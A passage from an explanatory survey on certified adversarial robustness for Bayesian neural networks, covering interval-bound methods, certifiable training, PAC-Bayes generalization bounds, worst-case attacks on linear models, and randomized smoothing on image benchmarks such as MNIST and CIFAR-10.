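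Later methods give tighter bounds. Steven Adams and colleagues bounded the average prediction layer by layer in "BNN-DP" (2023) and reported improvements of up to four orders of magnitude in tightness and speed. Ben Batten and colleagues (2024) used the network's gradient to decide how to expand each box, and their bounds on the probability of safety for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were up to 40% tighter.

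Many members of Wicker's group also trained BNNs to be easier to certify. In 2021 they changed the likelihood to combine the true label's probability on the clean image with a lower bound on that probability across the norm ball. This is a Bayesian counterpart of IBP training. They certified networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 and reported that the training could also improve calibration. Doan and colleagues call the perturbation limits in that work small.

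### Guarantees over many images

PAC-Bayes theory gives a different kind of guarantee, which covers the error rate on future images instead of the safety of one image. A common form of the bound holds with probability $1-\eta$ over the choice of $n$ training images:

$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\eta)}{2n}}.$$

The errors are averages over classifiers drawn from $q$, and the prior $p$ must not depend on the training images. With 12,000 images, a KL divergence of 100 and $\eta = 0.05$, the last term is about 7 percentage points. With a divergence of 10,000, which is plausible for a large network, it is 65 points and the bound is nearly useless.

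*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extends such bounds to attacked images by treating the changes to the images as random draws. It reports bounds low enough to be informative, and the measured error under worst-case attack stayed below them. But these results come from experiments that used the same attack for training and testing, so they don't cover an attacker who switches to another.

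For linear models, training can use the worst possible attack because it has an exact formula. Under an $L_2$ limit of $\varepsilon$, the worst change to an input is $\varepsilon\,\theta/\|\theta\|_2$ with a plus or minus sign, which moves the score by exactly $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2$. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) puts the resulting worst-case loss into the posterior and proves guarantees for unseen data. It also covers logistic regression, but deep networks have no such formula for the worst attack.

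### Comparison with ordinary certificates

In 2018 Sven Gowal and colleagues used IBP training to certify non-Bayesian networks on about 92% of MNIST test images at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 32% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. No published certificate for a BNN appears to reach these figures at the same limits.

This is to be expected from the method based on boxes, because a single network is a box of zero width, and widening the box can only widen the intervals computed for its units. Certifying a box is therefore never easier than certifying the network at its centre with the same method. The extra work gives a statement about a whole distribution of networks, and perhaps better calibration, but not a larger certified radius.

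Randomized smoothing avoids this drawback because its theorem also holds for classifiers that make random choices. An operator can draw a new network from the posterior for each noisy copy of an image, count the votes and calculate the certified radius with the usual formula. Sampling from the posterior enlarges the radius only if the sampled networks give the right label under noise more often than an ordinary network does.
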